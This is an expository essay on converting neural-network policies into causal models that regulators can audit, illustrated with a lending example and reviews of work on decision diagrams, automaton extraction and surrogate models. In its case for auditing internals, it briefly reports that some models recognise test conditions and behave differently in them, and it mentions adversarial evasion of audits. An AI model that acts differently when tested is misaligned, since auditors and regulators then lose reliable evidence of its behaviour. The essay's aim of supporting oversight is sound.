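# Whether learned policies can be converted into causal models a regulator can inspect

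## Learned policies, causal models and what an audit needs

A learned policy is a trained model that maps an input to a decision or action, such as a scan to a diagnosis, a patient's chart to a dose, or a loan application to an approval or refusal. Many are neural networks, and nobody writes down the rules these networks follow. Engineers choose a design and a training procedure, and the procedure adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit the examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) observes that people specify how these models learn but not what they learn.

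A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes it from its direct causes. A person can read the model and use it to predict what happens when someone sets a variable to a chosen value. Researchers have tried several ways of turning trained networks into causal models. If they succeed, a regulator could inspect a page of variables and rules instead of a file of weights.

Take a lender whose network reads three inputs from each application (yearly income, total debt, and whether the applicant has a past default) and returns "approve" or "refuse". Someone proposes that it works like this:

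- Affordable: yes if income is at least twice debt.
- Approve: yes if affordable and no past default.

This is a causal model with five variables. An applicant with an income of 60,000, debts of 20,000 and no past default gets the loan. If she applies with an income of 30,000 and the same debts, she does not get it. Setting "affordable" to yes by hand in her second application, without changing income or debt, changes the model's output to "approve".

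The network itself has no line labelled "affordable". It consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds them up, applies a simple fixed function and passes the result on. The network's hidden activity is the set of values that the units between input and output take for a given application. If a unit had a weight of 1 on income, −2 on debt and 0 on past default, its sum would be zero or more exactly when income is at least twice debt, and an inspector who found that unit could point to it. Trained networks seldom have units this easy to interpret. Barez and colleagues report that individual units often respond to several concepts that look unrelated to a person. If the network computes "affordable" at all, the concept may therefore be spread across many units that also represent other things.

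### Observing and intervening

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) formally defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with its possible values, plus one mechanism per variable that returns its value given the others. The mechanisms determine the arrows in the model's diagram. Y is a parent of X, with an arrow from Y to X, if changing Y alone changes what X's mechanism returns for some setting of the other variables. An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant, and the variables downstream can change in response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* adds that a causal model determines the truth or probability of counterfactual claims, such as "she would have got the loan with less debt".

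A hundred applications are enough to show why this matters to an auditor. Suppose 20 of the applicants have a past default and 80 do not. Of the 20, 15 fail the affordability test; of the 80, 20 fail it. Now suppose that the lender's policy, unlike the one proposed above, ignores past defaults altogether and refuses exactly the 35 people who fail. It will refuse 75% of the applicants with a default on file and 25% of the rest. Anyone who reads the decision log will suspect that the lender holds old defaults against people. But take the same hundred applications, change the default entry on each and run the policy again, and every decision stays as it was. In symbols, with "do" marking a value that someone has set by hand:

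P(refuse | default = yes) = 0.75

P(refuse | do(default = yes)) = P(refuse | do(default = no)) = 0.35

A Bayesian network is a directed graph of random variables, each with a probability table or function given its parents. It can fit the log perfectly and still be wrong about what causes what. An arrow from "past default" to "refuse" reproduces the log if the table gives a 75% chance of refusal with a past default and 25% without one. An arrow from "refuse" to "past default" reproduces it equally well, since 15 of the 35 refused applicants (43%) and 5 of the 65 approved ones (8%) have a past default. Neither arrow describes this lender's policy. A Bayesian network is a causal model only if its arrows also hold when someone intervenes, and the log alone is not enough to establish whether they do.

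An auditor with access to the policy can intervene on its inputs by editing an application and running the policy again. Intervening on "affordable" is harder because no field on the form holds it. The auditor has to know which of the policy's hidden activations represent it and change them during a run, for instance by copying in their values from another applicant's run (an interchange intervention).

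### The network is already a causal model

In a trivial sense, a neural network is already a causal model, with each unit as a variable and the unit's arithmetic as its mechanism. This model is complete and exactly correct, and it requires no conversion. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that there is an obvious sense in which people already know all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model. A post from the Stanford AI Lab describes something of a paradox here, because knowing every multiplication doesn't answer the questions people bring to a network, such as whether it treats all groups fairly or is safe to deploy. An inspector could trace a single refusal through millions of steps and still not know whether the policy has anything like a concept of affordability.

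The model at the other extreme is also trivial, with only two variables, the application and the decision, and an arrow from the first to the second. Explanation methods that use only inputs and outputs amount to causal models of this kind, as the Stanford AI Lab post points out. Such a model leaves out everything an inspector might want to know about how the application leads to the decision.

The useful models lie in between, at what the vision scientist David Marr called the algorithmic level. Researchers can measure and set every unit of a network exactly, which people who study the weather, brains or economies cannot do with their subjects. Geiger and colleagues argue that claims about a network's structure can therefore meet the highest standard of experimental testing. Such control requires access to the weights, which an outside auditor may not have.

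### What "a causal model of the policy" can mean

The phrase covers three different objects, and an audit that mixes them up can end with a good answer to the wrong question.

One is a model of the network's inner computation. Its variables stand for something in the hidden activity, so for the lender it would mean that some pattern inside the network represents "affordable", and that income and debt affect the decision through that pattern. Such a model is faithful if it describes the computation the network performs. An auditor could use it to understand how the policy reaches its decisions, and would then have some basis for predicting what the policy will do with applications unlike any that people have tried.

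A surrogate is a simpler model fitted to the policy's inputs and outputs, and it need not reflect how the policy works internally. The two-line loan rule would be an excellent surrogate if it matched 99 of every 100 decisions, even if nothing in the network corresponded to affordability. An auditor would use a surrogate to find out which changes to an application would change the outcome, such as whether an applicant would have got the loan with 5,000 less debt. An auditor who can run the policy gets a more reliable answer by trying the change on the policy itself, so the surrogate is useful mainly as a summary of many such trials.

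A model of a network's behaviour can differ from a model of its inner computation because, as Barez and colleagues stress, networks with identical behaviour may perform radically different computations, one of them robust and another a brittle shortcut. Imagine two networks that agree on every application in a test file where incomes run from 20,000 to 100,000. Internally, one compares income with twice the debt, while the other has in effect stored a debt ceiling for each income band in the training data. The same surrogate fits both. But they may give different answers for an applicant with an income of 300,000, and only a model of the inner computation would have revealed that risk beforehand.

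The remaining sense is the policy's world model, which represents how its environment behaves, not how the policy computes its decision. A loan policy might encode that people who lose their jobs tend to fall behind on payments, and a dosing policy might encode how a drug affects blood pressure. An auditor would want the world model to check whether the policy has the facts about borrowers or patients right, and whether those facts will still hold after a recession or in another hospital. The world model would not explain a particular refusal, because a network could accurately estimate whether someone will repay and then refuse them on other grounds.

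### The case for conversion

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), a paper on software auditing, describes AI auditing as a structured process that assesses past or present behaviour against predefined standards or regulations, which can be technical specifications, laws or voluntary principles. Even a large behavioural test may not be enough for such an audit, for several reasons given in a survey by Barez and colleagues. Test questions leak into training data, models pass tests by shortcuts, and some models recognise test conditions and behave differently in them. Tests can also show that a model has a capability, but not that it lacks one. Barez and colleagues would still keep behavioural testing because it is fast and inexpensive, whereas analysing a model's internals takes a lot of computing and researchers' time.

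So the argument for extracting a causal model has to earn that extra cost. It rests on four premises:

1. A model far smaller than the network describes how the network decides.
2. Available methods find that model.
3. Tests can tell the right model from wrong ones.
4. The content of the model answers the question that the regulator's rule poses.

If all four premises hold, a regulator who reads the extracted model learns something about the policy that outside testing would not have revealed. A method can do well on one premise and badly on another.

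A small model of the network may not exist. For many tasks a programmer can write a simple algorithm in terms people understand, but Geiger and colleagues treat whether it faithfully describes what the network does as a separate question. Instead of following the two-line rule, the lender's network might make hundreds of small, overlapping adjustments that add up to something close to it. The shortest accurate description could then be nearly as long as the network itself. Networks may also compute with concepts for which people have no words, a possibility that Barez and colleagues take seriously.

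Even someone who has guessed the causal model's variables correctly must still find which parts of the network represent them. Any unit, part of a unit's signal or group of units might represent "affordable", and the Stanford AI Lab post calls the resulting set of hypotheses astronomically large. The lab's researchers narrow the search with rules of thumb, including probes, which are small classifiers that detect a property from the network's hidden activity. Long outputs are also difficult to explain. According to Barez and colleagues, most current methods for finding circuits (parts of a network that carry out one behaviour) explain how a language model produces a single token, roughly a word or a piece of one. That is a serious limitation for a system that writes a clinical assessment, but not for a policy that returns one yes or no.

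The auditor also has to know that the model is the right one. Barez (2026), in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, gives a medical example in which a unit becomes active for a patient aged 72. The unit might detect age, but it might equally detect risk factors, numbers above 50, or elderly patients as a category. An auditor who assumes it detects age and removes it to correct an age bias may also remove legitimate assessment of risk. Barez proposes running cases on which the hypotheses disagree, such as a young patient with many risk factors and an old one with few. This method tests only hypotheses that somebody has thought of. On the loan policy, "income is at least twice debt" and "debt is below 25,000" will agree on many applications, and an auditor who never considers the debt ceiling has no reason to look for the applications on which they differ.

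The fourth premise can fail even when the first three hold. Suppose the two-line rule is exactly what the network computes. An inspector then knows that a past default blocks approval whatever the applicant's income. But the inspector cannot tell from the rule alone whether people with old defaults repay less often, or whether a different policy would refuse fewer people without losing the lender more money. Nor can the inspector tell whether the lender may lawfully use past defaults this way, which depends on duties that differ between credit and medicine.

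### Eight requirements for an audit of the internals

*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a position paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that behavioural testing alone cannot provide the verifiable safety guarantees that regulators demand, and that an audit of a model's internals must meet eight requirements. Under these requirements, experts in the relevant field define the safety properties, and technical auditors locate and validate the relevant circuits. The explanation is then translated into the experts' own terms, with an estimate of its coverage, which is the share of the policy's decisions or computation that it accounts for. If anyone corrects the network, the auditors verify that the correction lasts and check it for side effects.

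The paper argues that current methods fail on two of the eight. They cannot locate circuits automatically at scale, which is the same as the second premise. They also cannot translate what they find into the concepts of the field both faithfully and with a figure for coverage. For example, any loan officer would understand "The lender refuses people who cannot afford the loan." If that accounts for 92 of every 100 refusals, a regulator will want to know about the other eight, because they could be noise or a second rule that falls on one group of applicants. Without the figure, the regulator would not know that any refusals were unexplained. The paper makes its case by argument, and it also warns of adversarial evasion and of interpretability illusions, where an explanation looks right but is not.

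In an eight-part research agenda, Barez sketches how such an audit might work in a clinic, though the system is still a proposal. A general practitioner would ask a diagnostic model why it reached its conclusion and receive an account of its internal computation in medical terms. The test of success is whether doctors catch more of the model's mistakes, with a separate count of the correct answers that the explanation leads them to reject. This test is sensible, but it doesn't quite measure faithfulness, since a wrong account of the network could still prompt a doctor to look again at a bad diagnosis.

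An example in the agenda shows how much depends on the choice of variables. A patient with a cough and shortness of breath has just taken a long flight, and the model suggests a lung infection. In the example, the explanation is that the network gave too little weight to the flight, and so to jet lag. Many doctors would think of a blood clot in the lung. An extracted model with variables for infection and jet lag could match the network in every detail, but the doctor would still have to notice that it left out the clot.

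## Exact translation of a network into a graphical model

An exact translation of a network is a graph or logical formula that gives the same output as the network on every possible input. It covers all of the policy's decisions, so an auditor who had one could explain every refusal. Exact translation is plausible because some networks already closely resemble graphical models, and researchers have produced provably exact translations of small networks.

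### Why a sigmoid network looks like a Bayesian network

A sigmoid unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called the bias, then converts the total, a, to a number between 0 and 1 with the function σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)). Logistic regression uses the same formula for the probability that a yes-or-no variable is "yes" given its inputs. A network of sigmoid units can therefore be read as a Bayesian network with one yes-or-no variable per unit.

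For a single unit the two readings agree. They come apart once one unit feeds another. Suppose that for some applicant a hidden unit is on with probability 0.8, and that the output unit has a weight of 4 on it and a bias of −2. The network passes the number 0.8 forward as it stands:

σ(4 × 0.8 − 2) = σ(1.2) ≈ 0.77

In the Bayesian network the hidden variable is either on or off. The output probability is σ(2) ≈ 0.88 if it is on and σ(−2) ≈ 0.12 if it is off, so the overall probability is

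0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12 ≈ 0.73

A lender that approves at 0.75 would approve this applicant using the neural network's figure and refuse her using the Bayesian network's, although the two models have the same nodes, arrows and weights. The models agree if someone sets the hidden unit to 1 or 0 by hand. They differ only when the unit isn't fixed, because the neural network computes its output from the average of the hidden variable, whereas the Bayesian network averages the output over the variable's possible values. With 30 hidden units, that means averaging over about a billion combinations of values, which the neural network avoids.

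*A Connection between Feed-Forward Neural Networks and Probabilistic Graphical Models* (Schlesinger, 2017) shows that, in general, a feed-forward network, in which signals travel only from input to output, approximates a Bayesian network with the same graph. At each layer, the feed-forward network replaces the random values with their averages and treats those averages as observations for the next layer. When there are several outputs, the Bayesian network can represent how they vary together for a given input, but the feed-forward network cannot. Schlesinger therefore proposes training the Bayesian network instead, and reports better results on two image tasks. This doesn't help an auditor examining a lender that already runs the feed-forward network. *Constructing Deep Neural Networks by Bayesian Network Structure Learning* (Rohekar, Nisimov and colleagues, 2018) doesn't help either, because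 it derives the layout of a new neural network from a Bayesian network.

### Restoring agreement with an infinite tree

In *On Neural Networks as Infinite Tree-Structured Probabilistic Graphical Models*, Li, Thomson and colleagues (2023) keep the network's arithmetic unchanged and alter the graph to match it by copying nodes in two steps.

1. Wherever a unit feeds several others, each of those gets its own copy of the unit, together with copies of everything upstream of it. The graph becomes a tree for each output.
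2. Every node except the outputs is then replicated L times, again with everything upstream, and the weight on each copied link is divided by L.

The second step closes the gap between 0.77 and 0.73. It replaces the single hidden variable, which has a weight of 4, with L independent copies that each have a weight of 4/L and are on with probability 0.8. As L grows, the share of copies that are on approaches 0.8, and the output's total input approaches 1.2, as in the network. Sampling the copies gives an output probability of about 0.757 with 10 copies and 0.767 with 100, compared with the network's 0.769. Li and colleagues prove that in the limit every node's probability equals the output of the matching unit. The gradients, which guide training, also match.

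Some error remains for any finite L, and the tree grows quickly because the copying compounds from layer to layer. In a network with one output and three hidden layers of ten units, setting L = 100 turns the hidden layer nearest the output into 1,000 nodes, the one before it into a million, and the one before that into a billion.

Li and colleagues argue that the infinite model is valuable because it gives the whole network a precise meaning as a probability distribution over all its variables, including the hidden ones. They do not suggest that anyone build it. They also call the model easy to understand because it is a tree with the original network as its template. The procedure for building it is easy to understand, but it is the same for every sigmoid network and does not explain why a particular lender refused a particular applicant. The formal version of the tree also has undirected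 links, so it does not by itself specify what happens under intervention.

The paper's experiments test whether the theory suggests a better way to fine-tune networks. They measure calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match true ones. Even consistent improvements in calibration would be little evidence that an auditor could read the graph, and the results were mixed. On synthetic data, fine-tuning with a method based on L = 10 reduced the calibration error in nine of fourteen settings and increased it in the other five, mostly where the model that generated the data had large weights. On real data about forest cover, the error fell from 0.109 to 0.069 in one case and rose from 0.043 to 0.077 in another.

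### Compiling small networks into logic

A finite translation can be exact if every input and every unit's output is 0 or 1. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) studies such networks, in which a unit outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The weights can be any real numbers, but each unit has only finitely many possible inputs, so a logical formula can represent it exactly.

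One of their examples is a unit with three inputs, weighted 1.15, 0.95 and −1.05, that outputs 1 when the weighted sum is at least 0.52. Suppose the inputs stood for a steady job, savings and a past default. The unit would then be exactly equivalent to a rule that outputs 1 for anyone without a past default who has a job or savings, and for anyone with a past default who has both.

Shi and colleagues translate a whole network by turning each unit into a small logic circuit and connecting the circuits in the same pattern as the units. The result is exact but hard to query. A compiler therefore rewrites it in a stricter form, in which the branches that enter an "and" share no input variables and the branches that enter an "or" are never true together. These restrictions let a program count the input combinations that lead to "approve" without listing them, because it can multiply the counts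 at each "and" and add them at each "or".

Their main test case was a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones in black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels, with 98.74% accuracy. The compiled diagram had 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges. It is correct for all 2^256 possible images, a number with 78 digits, and so it can settle questions that no amount of testing could:

- **Which inputs are enough to fix a decision?** For one image of a zero, three white pixels guaranteed the answer "zero" whatever the other 253 pixels were. The researchers kept those three, redrew the rest to look like a one, and the network still answered "zero".
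- **Which inputs have no effect, or push only one way?** A block of pixels near the middle turned out to have no influence on the output at all. On a loan policy the same query could prove that the entry for past defaults never matters, or that more income never turns an approval into a refusal.
- **How many inputs must change before the decision does?** Two networks with the same design told ones from twos with 98.18% and 96.93% accuracy. Averaged over all possible images, it took 11.77 pixel changes to flip the first network's answer and only 3.62 to flip the second's.

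The diagram can be very large. For a single unit with n inputs and arbitrary weights, the known bound is about 2^(n/2) nodes, which for 256 inputs means 2^128. Building the diagram is NP-hard, so a method that is fast in every case is unlikely. If the weights are whole numbers, the bound drops to roughly n times the sum of the absolute values of the weights and threshold. Engineers can get whole numbers by rounding the weights and scaling them up, but each extra decimal digit multiplies the sum by ten. When Shi and colleagues tried this on a single unit with 256 inputs, one digit of precision gave about 97.8% accuracy and two digits gave 98.6%. At five digits, all ten runs ran out of memory.

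Rounding also means that the diagram is exact for the rounded unit but only approximate for the original. The researchers had altered the digit networks too, training them with sigmoid units and then replacing those with hard thresholds before compiling. If a lender kept using the original network, the diagram would exactly describe a similar policy rather than the one the lender was using.

One solution is to deploy the simplified network itself. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) compiles networks whose weights are single bits. Each unit only checks whether enough of its inputs have the right value, and by the whole-number bound its diagram grows no faster than about the square of the number of inputs. Whole networks are harder to compile because their units interact. *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023) describes several earlier compilers,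 including work by members of Shi's group, as limited to small networks.

### Extracting automata from networks that read sequences

Some policies are recurrent networks that read a sequence, such as a borrower's monthly payment record, one symbol at a time and update their hidden values after each. The natural translation of such a network is a finite automaton, a graph with a fixed number of states, an arrow out of each state for every symbol, and a verdict for each state. The rule "refuse anyone who has ever missed two payments in a row" can be written with three states: no current miss, one miss, and refused for good.

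In the early 1990s, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Giles, Miller and colleagues divided the range of each hidden unit into q equal intervals, giving q^N boxes for N units. They treated every box that the network entered as a state, recorded which state each input symbol led to, and merged states that behaved alike. From networks with six and ten hidden units, they recovered the ten-state automaton that had produced the training data. But other values of q gave different automata for the same network, most of them much larger, so the researchers preferred a small one that appeared repeatedly.

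Their automaton made no mistakes on the 65,535 test strings, while the networks it came from made a few, usually on fewer than 1% of the strings. *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) reports the same result for networks of eight units. This is welcome to someone who wants to discover the rule behind the data, but it is a defect in an audit because the automaton leaves out the network's errors, which the regulator most needs to see. Part of the cause is that a box of hidden values is not a true state. *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* (1996), by the same two researchers, attributes trained networks' poor performance on long strings to unstable internal representations of the states.

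Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, replace the fixed boxes with a learning algorithm, L\*, that queries the network. L\* must be able to check whether the network accepts a given string, which only requires running the network. It must also be able to check whether a proposed automaton matches the network on every string and, if not, find a string where it fails. Since testing every string is impossible, the method builds a second, coarse automaton from the network's hidden values and compares the two. When they classify a string differently, the method runs the network on that string. If the proposed automaton is wrong, L\* gets a counterexample, and if the coarse one is wrong, the method splits one of its states.

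The method worked well where a small automaton existed. For networks with 50 to 500 hidden values per layer, trained on random ten-state languages, it mostly returned automata of 10 or 11 states within 30 seconds. These automata agreed with the network on at least 99.8% of sampled strings. The older box method, with only two intervals per unit, often produced more than 60,000 states and had not finished after 1,000 seconds.

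Agreement between the two automata does not prove that either matches the network, as Weiss and colleagues acknowledge. In one run, the method stopped at a two-state automaton that fitted the network poorly. A small automaton also does not always exist. One network trained to recognise simple email addresses scored 100% on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. Within seconds, the method found that the network wrongly accepted "25.net". After about three minutes, the best automaton had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training data. The translation failed, but it exposed errors that had not shown up on the test set, which may be the more useful result for an auditor.

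Finite automata cannot represent some rules. Checking that brackets balance requires counting how many are open, and a fixed number of states cannot track an unlimited count. When Weiss and colleagues tried to extract this rule, each new automaton handled brackets nested one level deeper than the last, up to eight levels. A related difficulty arises with transformers, the design behind current language models. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) shows that a transformer can process certain nested grammars level by level, while the number of states an automaton needs for the same grammars grows exponentially with depth.

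### Exact but unreadable

If a compiler produced an exact diagram of a hospital's diagnostic network with four million nodes, no doctor could read it. A smaller diagram might not help much either, because its nodes stand for whatever the translation happened to use. For the digit networks that Shi and colleagues studied, the nodes are tests on pixels. They stress that the network had learned which sets of pixels separate zeros from ones in the training images, not the concept of what distinguishes the two digits.

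An exact translation can obscure even a simple rule, such as the lender's affordability rule, "income is at least twice debt". If income and debt are recorded in whole thousands up to 127, each takes seven binary digits. A decision diagram for the rule needs fewer than 20 nodes if it tests matching digits of the two amounts in turn. If it tests all the digits of income before any digit of debt, it needs well over 100, and each further digit roughly doubles that number. Both diagrams are exact, but neither has a node called "affordable", and an inspector who saw only the larger one would have trouble working out the rule.

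An exact decision diagram may not be faithful to how the network computes its decisions. For a fixed order of tests, two networks that compute the same function in different ways have the same fully reduced diagram. An auditor can use the diagram to predict the network's decisions, even for applications unlike any in the training data, but can't use it to find out whether the network has a concept of affordability.

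Such a diagram is perhaps most useful when a computer reads it. An auditor could compile the two-line loan rule in the same way, compare it with the compiled policy, and obtain every application on which they differ, along with an exact count. The count can mislead because it gives equal weight to every possible input, including unrealistic ones. For the more robust of the two digit networks, it took an average of 11.77 pixel changes to change its output across all possible images, most of which look like noise, but only 4.47 on real test images. A person must also propose the two-line rule, because the compiler does not generate it.

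## Causal models fitted to a policy's behaviour

An exact diagram of a network requires access to its weights and, so far, is possible only for small networks. An auditor who can only run the policy can record what it does and fit a surrogate model to the record. The surrogate's variables are observable from outside, such as the entries on a loan form, the decision and what happens afterwards. The surrogate is a causal model only if its predictions hold when someone sets one of these variables directly.

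Researchers usually score a surrogate by its fidelity, the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the policy. Even a surrogate with 100% fidelity may compute its outputs differently from the policy's network.

Most of the methods come from reinforcement learning, in which a policy (often called an agent) learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward.

### Distilling a policy into a decision tree

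A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on the input that ends in an action. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a method called VIPER that trains a tree to imitate a network:

1. Run the network and record each state it meets, together with the action it takes.
2. Draw a training sample from the records, favouring states in which a wrong action is costly.
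3. Fit a tree to the sample with a standard algorithm.
4. Let the tree take control, record the states it gets into, and label each with the action the network would have taken there. Add these to the records and return to step 2.

After a set number of rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that performs best in cross-validation. Step 4 is there because one small mistake can lead the tree into states that the network never reaches, where the original records offer no guidance. In step 2, the weight of a state s is

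V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the reward the network can expect from s onwards, and Q(s, a) is what it can expect if it first takes action a. The minimum is over all available actions, so the weight is the cost of the worst possible mistake.

On the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that matched the network's perfect score. An earlier method without VIPER's weighting needed 7,967 nodes. For a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and scored slightly lower than the network. A program can check trees of this size, but *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people cannot work through deep VIPER trees.

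The Pong tree also shows how much a surrogate's computation can differ from the network's. The network reads images of the screen, while the tree reads seven numbers that describe the ball and the paddle, so the tree does not describe how the network gets from pixels to a move. This was no problem for Bastani and colleagues, who wanted a controller they could verify and use instead of the network.

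### Action-influence models

A decision tree gives the conditions under which a policy takes an action, but not the action's purpose. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), Madumal, Miller and colleagues tried to answer questions such as "why did the agent do this?" and "why didn't it do that?" with an "action-influence model".

A person first draws a graph with arrows showing which of the environment's variables affect others, and labels each arrow with the action that activates it. In the strategy game StarCraft II, for example, the number of barracks affects the number of soldiers only when the agent trains soldiers. While the agent learns to play, a program records each state, action and next state, and uses regression to estimate an equation for each variable and action. To explain an action, the program follows the chain of arrows from that action to the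 reward. To explain why the agent did not take another action, the program simulates the alternative and reports how the two chains differ. When an agent built a supply depot instead of barracks, the explanation was that more depots were desirable because the goal was to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

The equations describe how the game responds to actions, not how the network chooses them. The program assumes that the agent acts to earn the reward at the end of the chain, so it would give the same explanation for an agent that built depots for no good reason. The same caution applies to a newer method in the survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025), because that method also bases its explanations on a causal model of the environment. Whether a policy itself encodes how its environment works is a separate question.

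Madumal and colleagues checked their models by using them to predict the agent's next action. With linear regression, accuracy ranged from 56.9% for a two-legged walking robot to 94.7% for StarCraft II. They also asked 120 people to predict the StarCraft agent's moves, scored out of 16. People who saw the causal explanations averaged 10.90, compared with 8.53 for those who saw no explanations. The gain was statistically significant but modest, given that answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8. The explanations had no significant effect on trust.

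### Learning the graph from recorded behaviour

Madumal and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to supply the graph in advance. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) instead learns the graph's arrows from recorded runs, although experts still choose the variables. In the strategy game MicroRTS, the variables are mostly counts of each type of unit on each side.

For every ordered pair of variables, a program fits a statistical model that predicts the change in the second variable from the first and all the others. It then compares the predictions with the first variable set to one standard deviation above its average and set to its average. If at least 97.5% of the estimated effects have the same sign, the program draws an arrow. The finished graph can also predict the agent's action from the variables with arrows into it. The researchers compared these predictions with those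 of an ordinary decision tree and a linear model in four environments:

| Environment | CausalXRL | Decision tree | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 91.4% | 94.1% | 88.5% |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 88.7% | 85.1% | 81.3% |
| PongDuel (two-player Pong) | 90.2% | 88.3% | 81.5% |
| MicroRTS-Lite (strategy game) | 86.0% | 80.3% | 75.3% |

The graph did better than the tree in every environment except the simplest. But the test set included only cases where the graph had an arrow into the action, so an auditor would also need to know how often it has one.

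The arrows are less certain than they appear from the accuracy figures. The program learns them from observation, on the assumption that the chosen variables include every common cause. If one is missing, the program can draw a false arrow, just as someone reading a lender's decision log can wrongly conclude that past defaults cause refusals. The arrows also depend on how strict the test is. Raising the threshold from 90% to 95% removed five arrows from a MicroRTS graph, and three more disappeared at 99%. The paper elsewhere interprets two of those three, which linked the agent's heavy and ranged units, as a trade-off in what the agent produces.

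Eight experienced players found the graphs useful, and predicted the agent's play correctly in eight of eight cases with the graphs and four of eight without them. The sample is too small to establish much, as the researchers acknowledge. They also state that the graphs are surrogates meant to match the policy's behaviour in the recorded runs, and do not recover the agent's internal reasoning or neural computations.

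### Perturbing the policy's actions

Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, run a trained policy many times and intervene by adding a small random shift to each action before it takes effect. They record the states, the actions and the total reward, Y, and learn two functions from these records. The function τ condenses all the states and actions of a run into a single number, Z, and the function ω converts the list of shifts into a single shift of Z. The result is a causal model with two variables, in which Z has a linear effect on Y, with some noise.

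Training adjusts the two functions to satisfy a condition called interventional consistency, which requires two procedures to give the same probability distribution over Z and Y for any set of shifts, i. The first procedure shifts the actions by i, runs the whole system and condenses the result with τ. The second shifts Z by ω(i) in the small model.

Suppose a lender's policy sets a borrower's credit limit in each of two months, and the second limit does not depend on the first. Each extra 100 of credit earns the lender 3 in the first month and 1 in the second. With limits measured in hundreds, a consistent summary is

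Z = 3 × first limit + second limit

Raising the first limit by 2 and lowering the second by 1 raises both Z and profit by 5. The sum of the two limits is not a consistent summary. Those changes raise the sum by 1, as does raising only the second limit by 1, but profit rises by 5 in the first case and by 1 in the second.

In practice the match is approximate. Kekić and colleagues match the means and variances of the two distributions and add a penalty that keeps Z close to a bell curve. They keep τ readable by building it as a sum of separate contributions from each variable at each moment, which they can plot as a heat map.

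With functions this flexible, many different summaries might fit equally well, and an auditor would have no reason to prefer one. Kekić and colleagues prove that if an exactly consistent summary exists, it is unique apart from its scale and starting point. The theorem has four main conditions:

- Noise and shifts enter the system by addition, and the noise in the states and actions is independent of the noise in the rewards.
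- The noise in the states and actions has a probability density whose Fourier transform is never zero, as is true of bell-curve noise.
- Z has some effect on Y.
- Consistency holds for every possible combination of shifts to the states and actions.

The proof starts with two summaries that both fit. Their difference must average to zero under every possible shift. This averaging is like blurring the difference with the noise. A blur whose Fourier transform is never zero destroys no information, so if the blurred difference is zero everywhere, the difference itself must be zero.

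The last condition is hard to meet. In their experiments with trained policies, the researchers shifted only the actions, not the states, so the theorem does not strictly apply to those results. They conjecture that if the shifts leave gaps, infinitely many summaries will satisfy the training objective. The theorem also covers only summaries of what happens in a run, not explanations of the network's internals, which may fail to be unique for other reasons.

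The method recovered the correct answer in ten artificial systems built with a known answer. The researchers then applied it to two policies that swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. The first policy received more reward when the pendulum started at the bottom right and swung clockwise than when it started at the bottom left and swung counterclockwise. The physics is symmetrical and the starting positions were random, so the difference came from a bias in the policy. An earlier version of the method, limited to linear functions, did not detect this bias. For the second policy, the learned ω indicated that a more negative torque late in the run would help. The researchers found that this policy often let the pendulum tip over in the positive direction and then swung it through a full turn to recover.

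The other task was table tennis with a simulated robot arm. Runs went well when the arm swung back before the ball arrived and forward as the ball arrived, and badly when the arm swung forward too early. Balls that travelled towards the outer edge of the table or bounced near the net were harder to return, which matched the positions where 400 missed balls had passed the racket.

These findings about when a policy fails are useful, and an auditor would want to know about the pendulum bias. But Z summarises the policy and its environment together, so balls near the net may be hard for this policy in particular or for any policy with that arm. Each dataset also took ten million runs (100 for each of 100,000 sets of shifts), so the method needs a simulator wherever a bad action could hurt someone.

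### Two loan policies that agree on every past applicant

Suppose a lender has a file of 1,000 past applicants from two districts. All 600 applicants from North earn at least 45,000, and all 400 from South earn at most 36,000. Two policies are available:

- The income policy approves anyone who earns at least 40,000.
- The district policy approves anyone from North.

The two policies make the same decision for all 1,000 applicants. An algorithm that fits a tree to those decisions finds two tests that make no errors, one on income and one on district, and its tie-breaking rule picks one of them. The resulting surrogate has a fidelity of 100% for both policies but uses the right variable for only one, and fitting it to more applicants of the same kind would not correct this.

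The policies disagree when someone changes an applicant's income or district but not both. If an applicant from South earns 50,000, the income policy approves her and the district policy refuses her. An applicant from North with 30,000 gets the opposite results. The auditor could also shuffle the district entries at random among the 1,000 applications. About 480 would then have a district that doesn't match their income, and the policies would disagree on all of them. A tree fitted to either policy's decisions on the shuffled file would split on the variable that policy uses.

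Other changes would not distinguish the two policies. Both moving an applicant from North to South and cutting her income from 60,000 to 30,000 turns an approval into a refusal under either policy. Raising or lowering everyone's income by up to 3,000 changes no decisions under either, because nobody in the file has an income that close to 40,000. An auditor who tried only small changes might conclude that the income policy ignores income. If the lender's proxy were spread over several entries, the auditor might have to change them together to flip a decision.

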